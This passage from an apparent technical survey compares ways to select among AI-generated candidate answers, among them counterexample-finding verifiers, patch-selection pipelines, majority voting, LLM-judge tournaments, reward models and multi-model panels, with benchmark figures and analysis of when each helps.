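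Being able to run code helped Arbiter find counterexamples, and so did training. The base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, found one for 16% of wrong programs without tools and for 41% with them. After training, it found one for 63%. On 900 programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, training also raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 71% to 87%. Tools are not essential for a strong model, since Claude Opus 4.8 found counterexamples for 76% of wrong programs without running anything.

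To select an answer, the system runs Arbiter on each candidate and picks at random among those Arbiter accepts most often. The table shows the results for LiveCodeBench programs written by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

| Selector | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Randomly generated inputs | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| CodeT | 72.7% | 70.5% |
| *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* | 73.6% | 73.7% |
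| Arbiter, one call per candidate | 76.8% | 82.6% |
| Arbiter, eight calls per candidate | 79.5% | 84.6% |
| Oracle selection | 81.1% | 86.3% |

With eight calls per candidate, Arbiter's recovery was about 90% for both pool sizes. It also gained from the larger pool, while CodeT did slightly worse. The comparison isn't exact, because Deng and colleagues took the other selectors' scores from earlier publications and generated new candidates for Arbiter. Arbiter may also have used far more computing power, since eight calls for each of 64 candidates means 512 calls per problem, and each call may involve running several programs.

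The selector uses only Arbiter's verdicts and never checks the counterexamples. A system in use usually has no reference solution to check them against, and a difference between a candidate's output and another program's doesn't alone show which is wrong. As with ordinary tests, a valid counterexample proves that a program is wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is correct. In the audit of 400 diagnoses, three competitive programmers found that counterexamples worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the incorrect or empty ones. A working counterexample is therefore good evidence for the explanation that comes with it as well as the verdict.

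### Choosing a few tests for another judge

One model can choose the tests and another can judge the results. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026), Claude Opus 5 read two buggy programs and wrote tests, each with an expected output. Claude Sonnet 5 then used the task and the test results to choose the better program, without seeing the code. The researchers kept only pairs for which a third model's choice of the better program matched the results of hidden tests, which probably removed many of the closest cases.

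When the prompt asked for tests without limiting the number, Opus wrote nearly 14 per pair. When the prompt demanded as few as possible, Opus wrote just under 2, but the judge chose correctly less often. A third kind of prompt described a game in which Opus lost a small fraction of a point for each test and a second player could add more tests. If the judge's final decision differed from the one based on Opus's first set, Opus would lose 4 or 8 points, depending on the version of the game. Opus therefore had a reason to include any test that might change the decision and to leave out the rest.

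The researchers ran only the first move, so no second player took part. With one version of this prompt, Opus wrote 2.5 tests per pair, and the judge chose the better program 86% of the time. The most demanding ordinary prompt produced slightly fewer tests, but the game prompts combined accuracy and brevity better.

When the judge also saw the code, its accuracy was 85%, a change well within the margin of error. This suggests that a few good tests can contain most of what a judge needs to compare two short programs. But the researchers don't report how well the judge did with the code and no tests, so it's unclear how much the tests added.

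The judge's instructions also guard against some of the errors described above. They tell the judge to check each expected output against the task, because a test may be wrong. They also remind it to name the better program, not the one in which it found a fault.

Hudson and colleagues then trained eight open models using rewards from a similar game. Six learned to write fewer tests. The researchers describe accuracy as close to flat, but it fell for seven of the eight models. The decline was statistically significant for only one model, which went from 4.1 tests to 1.8 while its judge's accuracy fell from 94% to 85%. That model had probably dropped some tests that mattered.

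### The cost of choosing among software patches

Running a program on a new input takes little time or compute for contest problems. Patches to large software projects are harder to test because a test has to work within the whole project. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that model-written tests must both run and clearly separate the candidates. It compares ways to choose among 16 patches by Qwen3-32B. A classifier that only read the patches solved 37.1% of tasks, while methods in which a model explored the project and wrote tests or a patch for comparison solved at most 35.0%. The best method solved 40.6% by having the model explore the project and write a list of requirements for judging the patches.

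Some systems therefore combine reading and running. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, describe a pipeline with four stages:

1. A trained verifier reads the full record of how an AI agent produced each patch, and the system keeps the better-scoring half.
2. The system runs existing tests to check whether the remaining patches break anything.
3. A model writes new tests for the task, and the system runs those too.
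4. The verifier's scores decide among the patches that are left.

With 16 candidates from the DeepSWE-Preview agent, choosing among the candidates took more tokens than writing them, about 1,035,000 per task compared with about 850,000. Most of the selection tokens went to reading the agents' long records, and only about a fifth went to writing the new tests.

LatentSift reduces the computation needed for the first stage by using the agent's hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally. The system saves these while the agent writes each patch, then compares them with hidden states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 unsuccessful earlier attempts. It combines this comparison with a small trained model's score and keeps the top half of the candidates. The verifier reads only the records of patches that remain at the final stage.

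This filter reduced the tokens used for selection by 62%, to about 392,000 per task. With it, the pipeline solved 60.1% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 59.3% originally. The difference is about four tasks in 500, so it is better evidence that the filter does no harm than that it improves selection. With two other agents, selection used about half as many tokens. The share of tasks solved rose from 46.6% to 47.7% for one and stayed at 54.2% for the other.

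Filtering is fairly easy here because the pool often contains several correct patches. Among tasks with at least one correct patch, LatentSift kept at least one 97.7% of the time and the original verifier 97.4%. Discarding half the patches at random would have done so 93.2% of the time. Han and colleagues do not report how the pipeline performs without the model-written tests, so it is unclear how much those tests help. LatentSift requires access to the agent's hidden states, which developers of closed models don't usually provide.

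## Does a judge choose better than majority voting?

A judge can beat majority voting on problems where the pool contains a correct answer but a wrong one is more common. Where the correct answer is the most common, a judge can at best match the vote. The overall result therefore depends on the mix of problems as well as on the judge. Prompted judges have scored from 10 percentage points below voting to 17 points above it.

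### What more votes do

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 35% of the time, and its remaining answers are all different. On a harder problem, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the most common wrong answer 40% of the time. The table shows how often a majority vote would be right, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | Correct 40%, leading wrong answer 35% | Correct 30%, leading wrong answer 40% |
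|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 16 | 59% | 32% |
| 100 | 72% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 97% | Under 0.1% |

On the easier problem, extra samples keep helping. On the harder one, voting helps slightly at first because it discards one-off mistakes. As more samples are added, though, the most common wrong answer becomes almost certain to win the vote.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over K independent samples returns the model's most common answer with a probability of at least

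1 − (m − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2),

where m is the number of different answers the model can give, and γ is the lead of the most common answer over the runner-up. The lead is squared, so half the lead requires four times as many samples for the same guarantee. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the most common answer is correct.

With only two possible answers, voting converges on the correct one if the model gives it more than half the time. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) shows that with three or more, the result also depends on how the mistakes are spread. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, voting over enough samples will choose it when the other 60% is split evenly between two wrong answers, but not when it all goes to one.

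On a set of problems, average accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. In one of Liu's examples, each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 90% of the time on seven tenths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Average accuracy is 75% with one vote and 79% with five, then falls towards 70% as more are added. The early gain comes from the easy questions. Once accuracy on those nears 100%, the continuing decline on the hard questions lowers the average.

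Likewise, if a judge is usually wrong about a requirement, taking the majority of its repeated votes makes the final verdict more likely to be wrong. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on 19.8% of the requirements it checked in coding tasks. On these requirements, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. The researchers had identified them from the same nine verdicts, so the zero was inevitable. The figures therefore illustrate the effect but don't test it independently.

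### Rescues and regressions

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call it a rescue when a system replaces a wrong majority answer with a correct one, and a regression when it does the opposite. Replacing one wrong answer with another changes nothing, so

change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / number of problems.

Three open reasoning models each generated 16 samples for each of 150 competition mathematics problems. Majority voting was right 78.4% of the time, and the pool of samples contained a correct answer 87.7% of the time. A perfect judge could therefore add at most 9.3 percentage points. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was missing from the pool more often than not.

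Given these figures, a judge has little room for error. If it overturned 5% of the correct votes, it would lose 3.9 points, and to break even it would have to correct 42% of the wrong votes that it could correct.

The larger model gpt-oss-120b chose among the five most common answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, on problems where that model's samples disagreed substantially. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on one set of problems and fell by 1.1 on another. When the models judged their own leading answers, a rule requiring unanimous verdicts raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on each set.

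Writing and running programs worked more consistently. The system replaced the majority answer if at least six of eight new programs agreed on a different one, which produced 2.6 rescues per 100 cases and no regressions. But this method can find answers that the original pool lacked, so it does more than choose among existing candidates.

A weak judge may add almost nothing to voting. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, had a 7-billion-parameter judge choose among four candidates from small models. The judge got five more answers right than voting on 500 school mathematics problems, and one more right on 300 questions that required combining facts from several documents. On another 30 multi-document questions, the judge scored 10% and voting 20%, a difference of only three questions.

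For the document questions, the researchers then let the judge's choice replace the majority answer only if the judge's choice appeared word for word in the documents and the majority answer did not. If neither appeared, the system could use a newly derived answer that appeared in the documents. Accuracy rose to 17.3%, against 15.3% for voting, a difference of six questions out of 300. The rule is a sensible precaution, but some of this small gain may come from the new answers.

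On code, S* beat voting by about ten points in the comparison described earlier, though it also debugged its candidates before choosing.

### A tournament with several criteria

Guan and Du's aspect-wise pairwise tournaments are the most extensive test here of a prompted judge against voting. Eight candidates for each problem compete in a knockout. The judge decides each match using five prompts, each covering one aspect of the solutions. For mathematics, three of the prompts cover the handling of units, domain knowledge and edge cases. The other two cover general correctness. In one, the judge looks for mistakes, and in the other it assesses overall quality and clarity.

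Each judge compares the two candidates in both orders and can answer "no preference". If it picks the same candidate twice, that candidate gets its vote. If its choices conflict, the system gives its vote to one of the two at random. "No preference" counts as an abstention. The candidate with more votes advances, and the system breaks ties at random.

The random votes can reverse a result. Suppose two judges consistently prefer A, one consistently prefers B, and two contradict themselves, so their votes are random. B wins 3–2 if both random votes go to B, which happens a quarter of the time. If contradictory verdicts counted as abstentions, A would always win 2–1.

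The tests covered five tasks:

- AIME: 150 problems from an American mathematics competition.
- HMMT: 93 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.
- HLE: 300 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.
- Legal move: 300 chess games in which the model must complete the last move with a legal destination square.
- Best move: 300 chess positions in which the model must suggest a strong move. A chess engine scores the resulting position in pawns, and higher is better.

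Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the candidates. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's candidates, and GPT-5-mini judged the others. The table also includes a plain judge, which received the question "which solution is better?" without any criteria.

| Generator | Selector | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Legal move | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Voting | 96.7% | 50.5% | 48.0% | 99.0% | 0.03 |
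| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain judge, one call | 94.7% | 47.3% | 42.7% | 96.0% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain judge, five calls | 95.3% | 49.5% | 43.3% | 96.7% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Five criteria | 98.0% | 54.8% | 49.7% | 98.7% | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | Voting | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% | 1.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | Plain judge, one call | 66.7% | 28.0% | 10.3% | 59.3% | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.2 | Plain judge, five calls | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% | 1.52 |
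| GPT-5.2 | Five criteria | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% | 1.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | Voting | 21.3% | 7.5% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | Five criteria | 31.3% | 10.8% | 14.3% | 15.7% | 1.22 |

The numbers of calls are per match and leave out the repeat in the other order.

The tournament with five criteria was the best method in 14 of 15 combinations of generator and task. The other methods were voting, a trained reward model, and a method in which the same judges approved or rejected each candidate separately. The exception was Gemini on the legal moves task, where voting got one more problem right. Guan and Du calculated confidence intervals for the two larger generators' ten comparisons with voting, and eight of the intervals excluded zero.

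Voting may be a weak baseline on the legal-move task. With GPT-5.2, it scored 52.7%, below the 57.3% for a single answer. A piece can have several legal squares, so votes for correct answers may be split among them, and a common wrong answer can get the most votes. This probably explains some of the tournament's 17-point advantage over voting on this task.

### The criteria helped more than the comparisons

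The plain judge used the same model and the same knockout, and handled order the same way. With one call per match, it beat voting in only 4 of 10 comparisons, and two of those wins were by a single problem. Five calls per match raised all ten scores, but the judge still beat voting in only four comparisons. In this study, comparing candidates in pairs was not enough to make a judge better than voting.

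The method that approved or rejected each candidate separately used criteria but no comparisons. In nine of the ten combinations, it beat the plain judge with five calls, even though it needed 40 calls per problem rather than 70. Using both criteria and comparisons worked better still.

Guan and Du's explanation is that five calls to one plain judge tend to repeat the same mistakes, while judges with different criteria make different ones. This fits Kohli's finding that shared errors limit what a panel can add. But every criterion prompt also includes an instruction to think out loud. If the plain prompt did not, some of the difference could come from the extra reasoning.

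Written criteria also let a user favor qualities such as conciseness, which a vote on final answers cannot do. When the researchers added a judge for conciseness and counted its vote three times, the chosen mathematics solutions became 8% to 16% shorter, and no setting lost more than three correct answers.

### Were the judges too weak?

The judges for the two larger generators were weaker than the models whose work they judged. In another experiment, Guan and Du had the judge models answer each question eight times and take a vote. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.0% on HLE this way, compared with 48.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5-mini scored 53.3% on AIME, compared with 66.0% for GPT-5.2.

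The plain judge's poor record may therefore be due more to the models used than to judging itself. It trailed voting by the most, 5.3 points of accuracy, on HLE with Gemini's candidates, where the gap between judge and generator was also the widest. A plain judge as strong as the generator might have beaten voting more often.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each judged their own candidates, the tournament with criteria beat voting in all ten comparisons. Some margins were small, such as a single problem for Flash on HMMT. The researchers did not test a judge without criteria in this setting, so it is unclear how one as strong as the generator would compare with voting.

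Qwen3-8B was the opposite case because its judge was a much stronger model. The obvious alternative there is to have the judge answer the problem itself.

| Task | Qwen3-8B answers, GPT-5-mini judges | GPT-5-mini answers and votes |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 31.3% | 53.3% |
| HMMT | 10.8% | 25.8% |
| HLE | 14.3% | 10.0% |
| Legal move | 15.7% | 43.7% |
| Best move | 1.22 | 0.61 |

Answering directly was much better on three of the five tasks, and it took eight calls instead of 70. Choosing was better on HLE and the best-move task, so a model can sometimes choose a better answer than it would usually write.

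Ma and Zhang reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They used eight answers from a stronger model, Qwen3-30B, to correct the votes of two weaker ones. The weakest model's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.6% at best, but a vote among the eight Qwen3-30B answers alone was right 84.0% of the time. Correcting the other model, gpt-oss-20b, gave 86.0% at best, two points more than the Qwen3-30B vote, a difference that chance could explain.

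### How reliable the matches were, and what they cost

The five criteria together identified the correct candidate in 78.4% to 92.3% of matches against a wrong one, depending on the task and generator. Accuracy was lowest on HLE and highest on legal moves.

The judges' preferences were also mostly consistent with a ranking. Guan and Du checked every group of three candidates for cycles and found none in 89% to 98% of groups, depending on the judge. Random choices would avoid cycles in 75% of groups, so 89% is less impressive than it looks.

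The judge's position bias depended on which model had written the solutions. On HMMT problems, GPT-5-mini chose the first solution 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written the candidates and 68% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written them. A correction based on one model's solutions would have made the bias worse for the other's.

The knockout format lost some accuracy compared with a full round-robin, which the researchers ran for GPT-5.2's legal moves, using 28 matches per problem instead of seven. The round-robin scored 75.7%, compared with 70.0% for the knockout and 80.0% for oracle selection. A single answer scored 57.3%, so the knockout achieved about 56% of the possible gain and the round-robin about 81%. Redrawing the knockout at random usually changed the score by a few points at most.

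The tournament needs 70 judge calls for eight candidates, while voting needs none. Each call contains the problem and two full solutions, so the tournament can use up to about four times as many input tokens as approving or rejecting each candidate separately. The tournament is also slower, because each round must wait for the previous one to finish.

Guan and Du compared the methods at equal numbers of candidates, not at equal cost. For the same money, a voting system could draw more samples. That would help where the correct answer has a narrow lead, but where a wrong answer leads, it would make voting more likely to choose that answer.

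### When correct samples are a minority

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, measured selection separately on problems where correct samples were a minority and on problems where they were a majority. The selector was a trained verifier rather than a prompted judge, but any selector can improve on voting in the first case and do worse in the second.

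Korman trained an "inverse" model to reconstruct the reasoning that leads from a question to a given answer. To score a candidate, the system gives this model the question and the candidate's final answer, then measures how probable the candidate's reasoning is under the model, averaged over its tokens. During training, the model learned to give reasoning that led to correct answers higher probabilities than reasoning that led to wrong ones.

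Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, generated 32 candidates per problem. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The table covers only problems with both correct and wrong candidates.

| Task | Correct samples | Problems | Inverse model | Voting | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
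| Countdown | Majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K | Minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K | Majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

Korman writes that voting can do no better than random choice when correct samples are a minority, but on Countdown voting did about twice as well as random choice. A correct answer with less than half of the samples can still be the most common one if the other samples are split among different wrong answers, as in Liu's example with three answers.

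GSM8K is a more informative test than Countdown, despite the striking Countdown result. A program can check a proposed Countdown solution with simple arithmetic, so a real system would need neither voting nor a verifier for that puzzle. On GSM8K, compared with voting, the inverse model gained about 27 problems where correct samples were a minority and lost about 23 where they were a majority. Its overall accuracy was 76.5%, against 75.4% for voting, a difference that chance could easily explain.

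The same figures show how much the result depends on the mix of problems. On GSM8K, the inverse model gained 19 points on problems where the correct answer was in the minority and lost 7 on the others. It therefore breaks even when about 27% of problems have a correct minority, and the actual share was 30%. If a stronger generator had brought that share below 27%, voting would have been more accurate.

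A verifier can also stop sampling early, because it can accept a good candidate as soon as one appears, while voting requires enough samples for one answer to build up a lead. On Countdown, the inverse model reached 96.2% accuracy with about four samples per problem, while voting reached 75.3% with all 32. On GSM8K, the two had almost the same accuracy at four samples.

### Combining votes with a judge's scores

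A system can combine majority voting with a judge. In weighted voting, the judge scores each candidate, and the system adds that score to the total for the candidate's answer instead of adding one vote.

In the earlier example, two candidates answered 56, which is correct, and three answered 8. The correct answer wins a weighted vote only if its candidates' average score is more than 1.5 times the average for the others. If the judge gives the correct candidates 90 each and the wrong ones 65 each, the totals are 180 and 195, so the system returns 8. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate would have returned 56. Lenient judges, which give most candidates similar high scores, will therefore rarely change the result of a vote. Squaring the scores gives the judge more influence. In this example, the totals become 16,200 and 12,675, so the system returns 56.

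*Best-of-Majority* (2025) cites earlier work in which weighted voting did better than plain voting. However, it proves that both can keep returning inferior answers no matter how many samples the system draws, even if the scores are exactly right. In weighted voting, a wrong answer with a low score can still win if it appears often enough.

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for combining a judge with majority voting. The study used five fixed pools of candidate answers for each of 16,278 questions, mostly about science, medicine and reasoning. Majority voting was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 70.8% to 71.0% for rules that combined each answer's frequency with a judge's ranking of the candidates. Both methods chose from the same pools, so the gain came entirely from selection. Most of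 it came from cases where a popular wrong answer had outnumbered the correct one.

A judge can pick a correct answer that only a minority of candidates give, but it becomes unreliable when that minority is very small. Ji and colleagues measured how often the judge ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one from the same pool. On the questions the generator got right least often, the judge did this less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The judge's accuracy rose steeply on questions the generator got right more often, reaching half of its eventual advantage over chance when about 15% of the generator's answers were correct.

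The pattern remained when every pool contained exactly two correct candidates and six wrong ones, so the number of correct candidates doesn't explain it. Questions that a model rarely answers correctly also seem to produce mistakes that are harder to recognize. Voting and the judge are both most likely to fail on these questions.

Letting the models discuss their answers improved accuracy only slightly over majority voting. On 2,450 medical questions, a committee that reviewed its members' answers was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 41.1% for voting, and used more than twice as many tokens. When a wrong answer was more common among the members than the correct one, the committee chose the wrong answer 73% of the time.

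### Answers that cannot be counted

Voting doesn't work for essays, medical advice or explanations, but a judge can choose among them. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, two small models answered 200 medical and 200 scientific questions, with up to 40 candidate answers per question. Either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B judged the answers.

The chosen answers scored higher than a single sampled answer in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and number of candidates. The average gain was 7.8 points out of 100 with four candidates and 17.2 with 40. The candidates' average quality changed little as the pool grew, so the improvement came from selection.

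Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the final answers using the same question-specific criteria that the judges had used to choose them. A judge could therefore choose an answer that appeared to meet the criteria but contained a mistake, and the grader could score it highly for the same reason. One of the judges also came from the same model family as the grader, which makes shared errors more likely.

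These conditions are more favourable than those in most real uses, where nobody has written criteria for each question in advance. The gains show that a judge can find answers that meet a known standard, even when the answers can't be counted as votes. The study did not test how much people would have preferred those answers.

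## Does a judge choose better than a trained verifier?

The answer depends on the judge's size and on what it assesses. In a 2025 benchmark, two judges with 70 billion parameters chose complete answers better than the best reward model, but smaller judges did worse. A process reward model with 7 billion parameters beat all ten judges at guiding a solution step by step. In a 2026 test with newer models, a model that scored its own answers usually did worse than trained verifiers.

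### How developers train a verifier

An outcome reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers give it an output that is a single number and train it on answers labelled correct or incorrect. One common method uses pairs. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, used it to train verifiers for Python programs. A generator wrote 128 programs for each of about 12,000 problems, and the researchers ran the programs to label them. They then drew up to six pairs per problem, each with a correct program w and an incorrect program l. Training reduces the loss

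loss = −log σ(V(w) − V(l)),

where V is the verifier's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.47 if the correct program scores half a point higher, and 0.97 if it scores half a point lower. Both programs solve the same problem, so the verifier can't reduce the loss just by recognizing which problems are easy. It has to learn differences between candidates, which Landesberg found that judges' scores often fail to reflect.

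A process reward model learns from labels for individual steps. People can write these labels, or a program can estimate them. Math-Shepherd, for example, samples several continuations from a step and counts how many reach the correct answer. Both methods take more resources than labelling whole answers, which is one reason Orlanski and colleagues left process reward models out of their study.

Reward models normally score each candidate alone on a continuous scale, which rules out order effects and makes ties rare. But the scores depend on patterns in the training data that may not hold elsewhere. Orlanski and colleagues trained their verifiers on programming contests and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. On GSM8K, their larger verifier chose a correct program from 64 candidates 87.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% for returning the most common program. On HumanEval, which was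 not in the training data, the verifier was correct 81.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the most common program. The verifier did better on MBPP, which was also not in the training data, with 69.7% against 66.4%.

### Ten judges against reward models

JETTS, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, compares reward models with ten models trained specifically to judge, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. Eight models generated the answers, including general-purpose Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models and models specialized in mathematics or code. All of these models are now several generations old.

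The benchmark covers mathematics, programming and following instructions. Each problem has ten candidates: the generator's greedy answer and nine random samples. Judges compared every pair in both orders, and those that could also rate single answers did so in a separate test. Zhou and colleagues report the better of the two results as

helpfulness = (judge − greedy) / (oracle − greedy).

Helpfulness is recovery measured from the greedy answer instead of from random choice. On one set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's greedy answers were correct 86.6% of the time and random candidates 81.5%. SFR-Judge 70B chose a correct program 84.2% of the time, which is better than random choice but worse than the greedy answers. Its recovery was 21% and its helpfulness was −0.33.

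The table shows average helpfulness for some of the judges and for the alternatives.

| Selector | Choosing a complete answer | Step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 0.072 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 |
| Best outcome reward model, 27B | 0.113 | – |
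| Process reward model, 7B | – | 0.195 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

Size explains much of the two best judges' lead over the reward models. In the two pairs where a judge and a reward model had the same size and training data, the reward model did better. In the published results, the average helpfulness of Skywork-Critic 8B is 0.039, compared with about 0.09 for its matching reward model. The OffsetBias judge averages −0.02, compared with about 0.05 for the OffsetBias reward model. The reward models also needed only ten scoring passes per problem, while a judge made 90 comparisons.

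Judges helped most with following instructions and less with mathematics. No judge reliably improved on the greedy answer for code. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with a judging prompt roughly matched the greedy answer overall. Trained judges of similar size did better on instructions and mathematics but worse on code, so training a model to judge may have made it worse at choosing code.

On the two mathematics datasets where a program could count answers, majority voting did better than the best of the three reward models in nine of 12 combinations of generator and dataset, and tied in two. The table shows the share of correct choices for four generators on the hardest MATH problems, using the best reward model for each generator.

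| Generator | Greedy answer | Reward model | SFR-Judge 70B | Voting | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 18.7% | 24.6% | 29.7% | 25.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57.1% | 59.3% | 64.1% | 62.6% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.8% | 50.0% | 51.8% | 52.5% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63.0% | 66.0% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 82.8% |

On these datasets, SFR-Judge 70B beat voting on answers from the two smaller generators but not on answers from the two larger ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no judge reliably outperforms voting on them.

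### Guiding and correcting an answer

The step-by-step search in JETTS uses the selector while the generator is still writing. The generator proposes ten first steps, the selector keeps five, and the generator writes two continuations of each. This repeats until the solutions are complete, and the selector then chooses one. In this search, the process reward model scored 0.195 and the best judge 0.138, although the judge was ten times as large. The judges had not been trained on unfinished answers. Letting the generator finish each solution before the judge compared them helped seven of the ten judges in mathematics.

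Judges can also explain what is wrong with an answer, while a reward model only gives a score. In a third test, the generator revised its greedy answer up to nine times using the judge's criticism. No judge made this method work better than both keeping the original greedy answer and choosing among ten samples. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 of the revisions and found that judges often praised wrong answers for being easy to follow, or criticized the style of correct ones. Some of the resulting revisions turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

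### A panel that solves the problem itself

Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared several ways to choose from the same pools of 12 candidate answers by Qwen3-235B. In one, the model scored its own candidates. Four others used trained verifiers. In the last, four models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and the system chose a candidate that matched their most common answer.

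| Selector | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Model scoring its own candidates | 93.2% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| Process reward model, 7B | 92.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Process reward model, 72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| Outcome reward model, 72B | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Verifier that writes out its reasoning, 14B | 93.6% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 26.8% |
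| Panel | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Oracle selection | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

The model that scored its own candidates beat a trained verifier only once, by 0.4 percentage points. But all four verifiers did worse than majority voting on the science questions. At least three of them had been trained mainly on mathematics.

The panel clearly beat both process reward models on MATH-500. Its one-point lead over the outcome reward model on MATH-500 and its lead over the larger process reward model on GPQA could both be due to chance. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

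The panel's members also contribute new solutions, which is an advantage unrelated to judging. On AIME 2024, the panel's own most common answer was correct 70.0% of the time. Using the panel to choose from Qwen's candidates gave only 56.7%, because those candidates often didn't include the correct answer. On MATH-500, selection did better, at 96.6% compared with 95.6% for the panel's own answers.

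The method works because different models tend to make different mistakes. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model and 0.47 for models from different families. But a panel can't detect a mistake that all its members share. If s is the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer, all M members agree on that answer with probability

s^M × P(all M are wrong).

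For example, if four models are all wrong on the same 20% of questions and s is 0.6, they all give the same wrong answer about 2.6% of the time. The measured rate was 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% on GPQA.

### Training a verifier for law

Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, tested seven reward models on five sets of multiple-choice legal questions. They trained two of the models partly on legal material. They did not test a prompted judge, so the study compares verifiers only with voting.

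With 16 candidates, the larger, 70-billion-parameter legal reward model beat voting by a relative 4.5% when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the answers. The gain fell to 2.2% when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers and to 1.2% with a 70-billion-parameter model.

With the largest generator, the reward model beat voting on average almost entirely because of one benchmark with 32 options per question, where it led by 10.2%. It was 0.6% ahead on bar exam questions and 1.3% to 2.1% behind on the other three benchmarks. Without the 32-option benchmark, it would have been about 1% behind on average.

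Romano and colleagues attribute the exception to the number of options. The difficulty of the questions may also matter, because more options should scatter the wrong votes, which could make voting easier rather than harder. In related tests on this benchmark, the same generator was right only about a fifth of the time even with a verifier's help, so correct answers were probably often in the minority, where voting is weakest. At that accuracy, a relative gain of 10% is only about two percentage points.

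Legal training helped most in the 70-billion-parameter verifier and made little difference in the 8-billion-parameter one. A process reward model trained on several subjects, including law, was better at choosing among complete answers than outcome reward models of the same size.

### Verifiers and judges for software patches

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier called R4P that works more like a listwise judge (*Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*). It reads four patches for the same software problem, reasons about them, and lists the ones it classifies as correct. The researchers started with 14,628 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labelled by running tests, and rewarded R4P for the share of patches in each group that it classified correctly.

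Showing R4P the patches together helps because models that judge each patch separately accept too many faulty ones. But R4P's verdict on one patch may then depend on the other three and their order.

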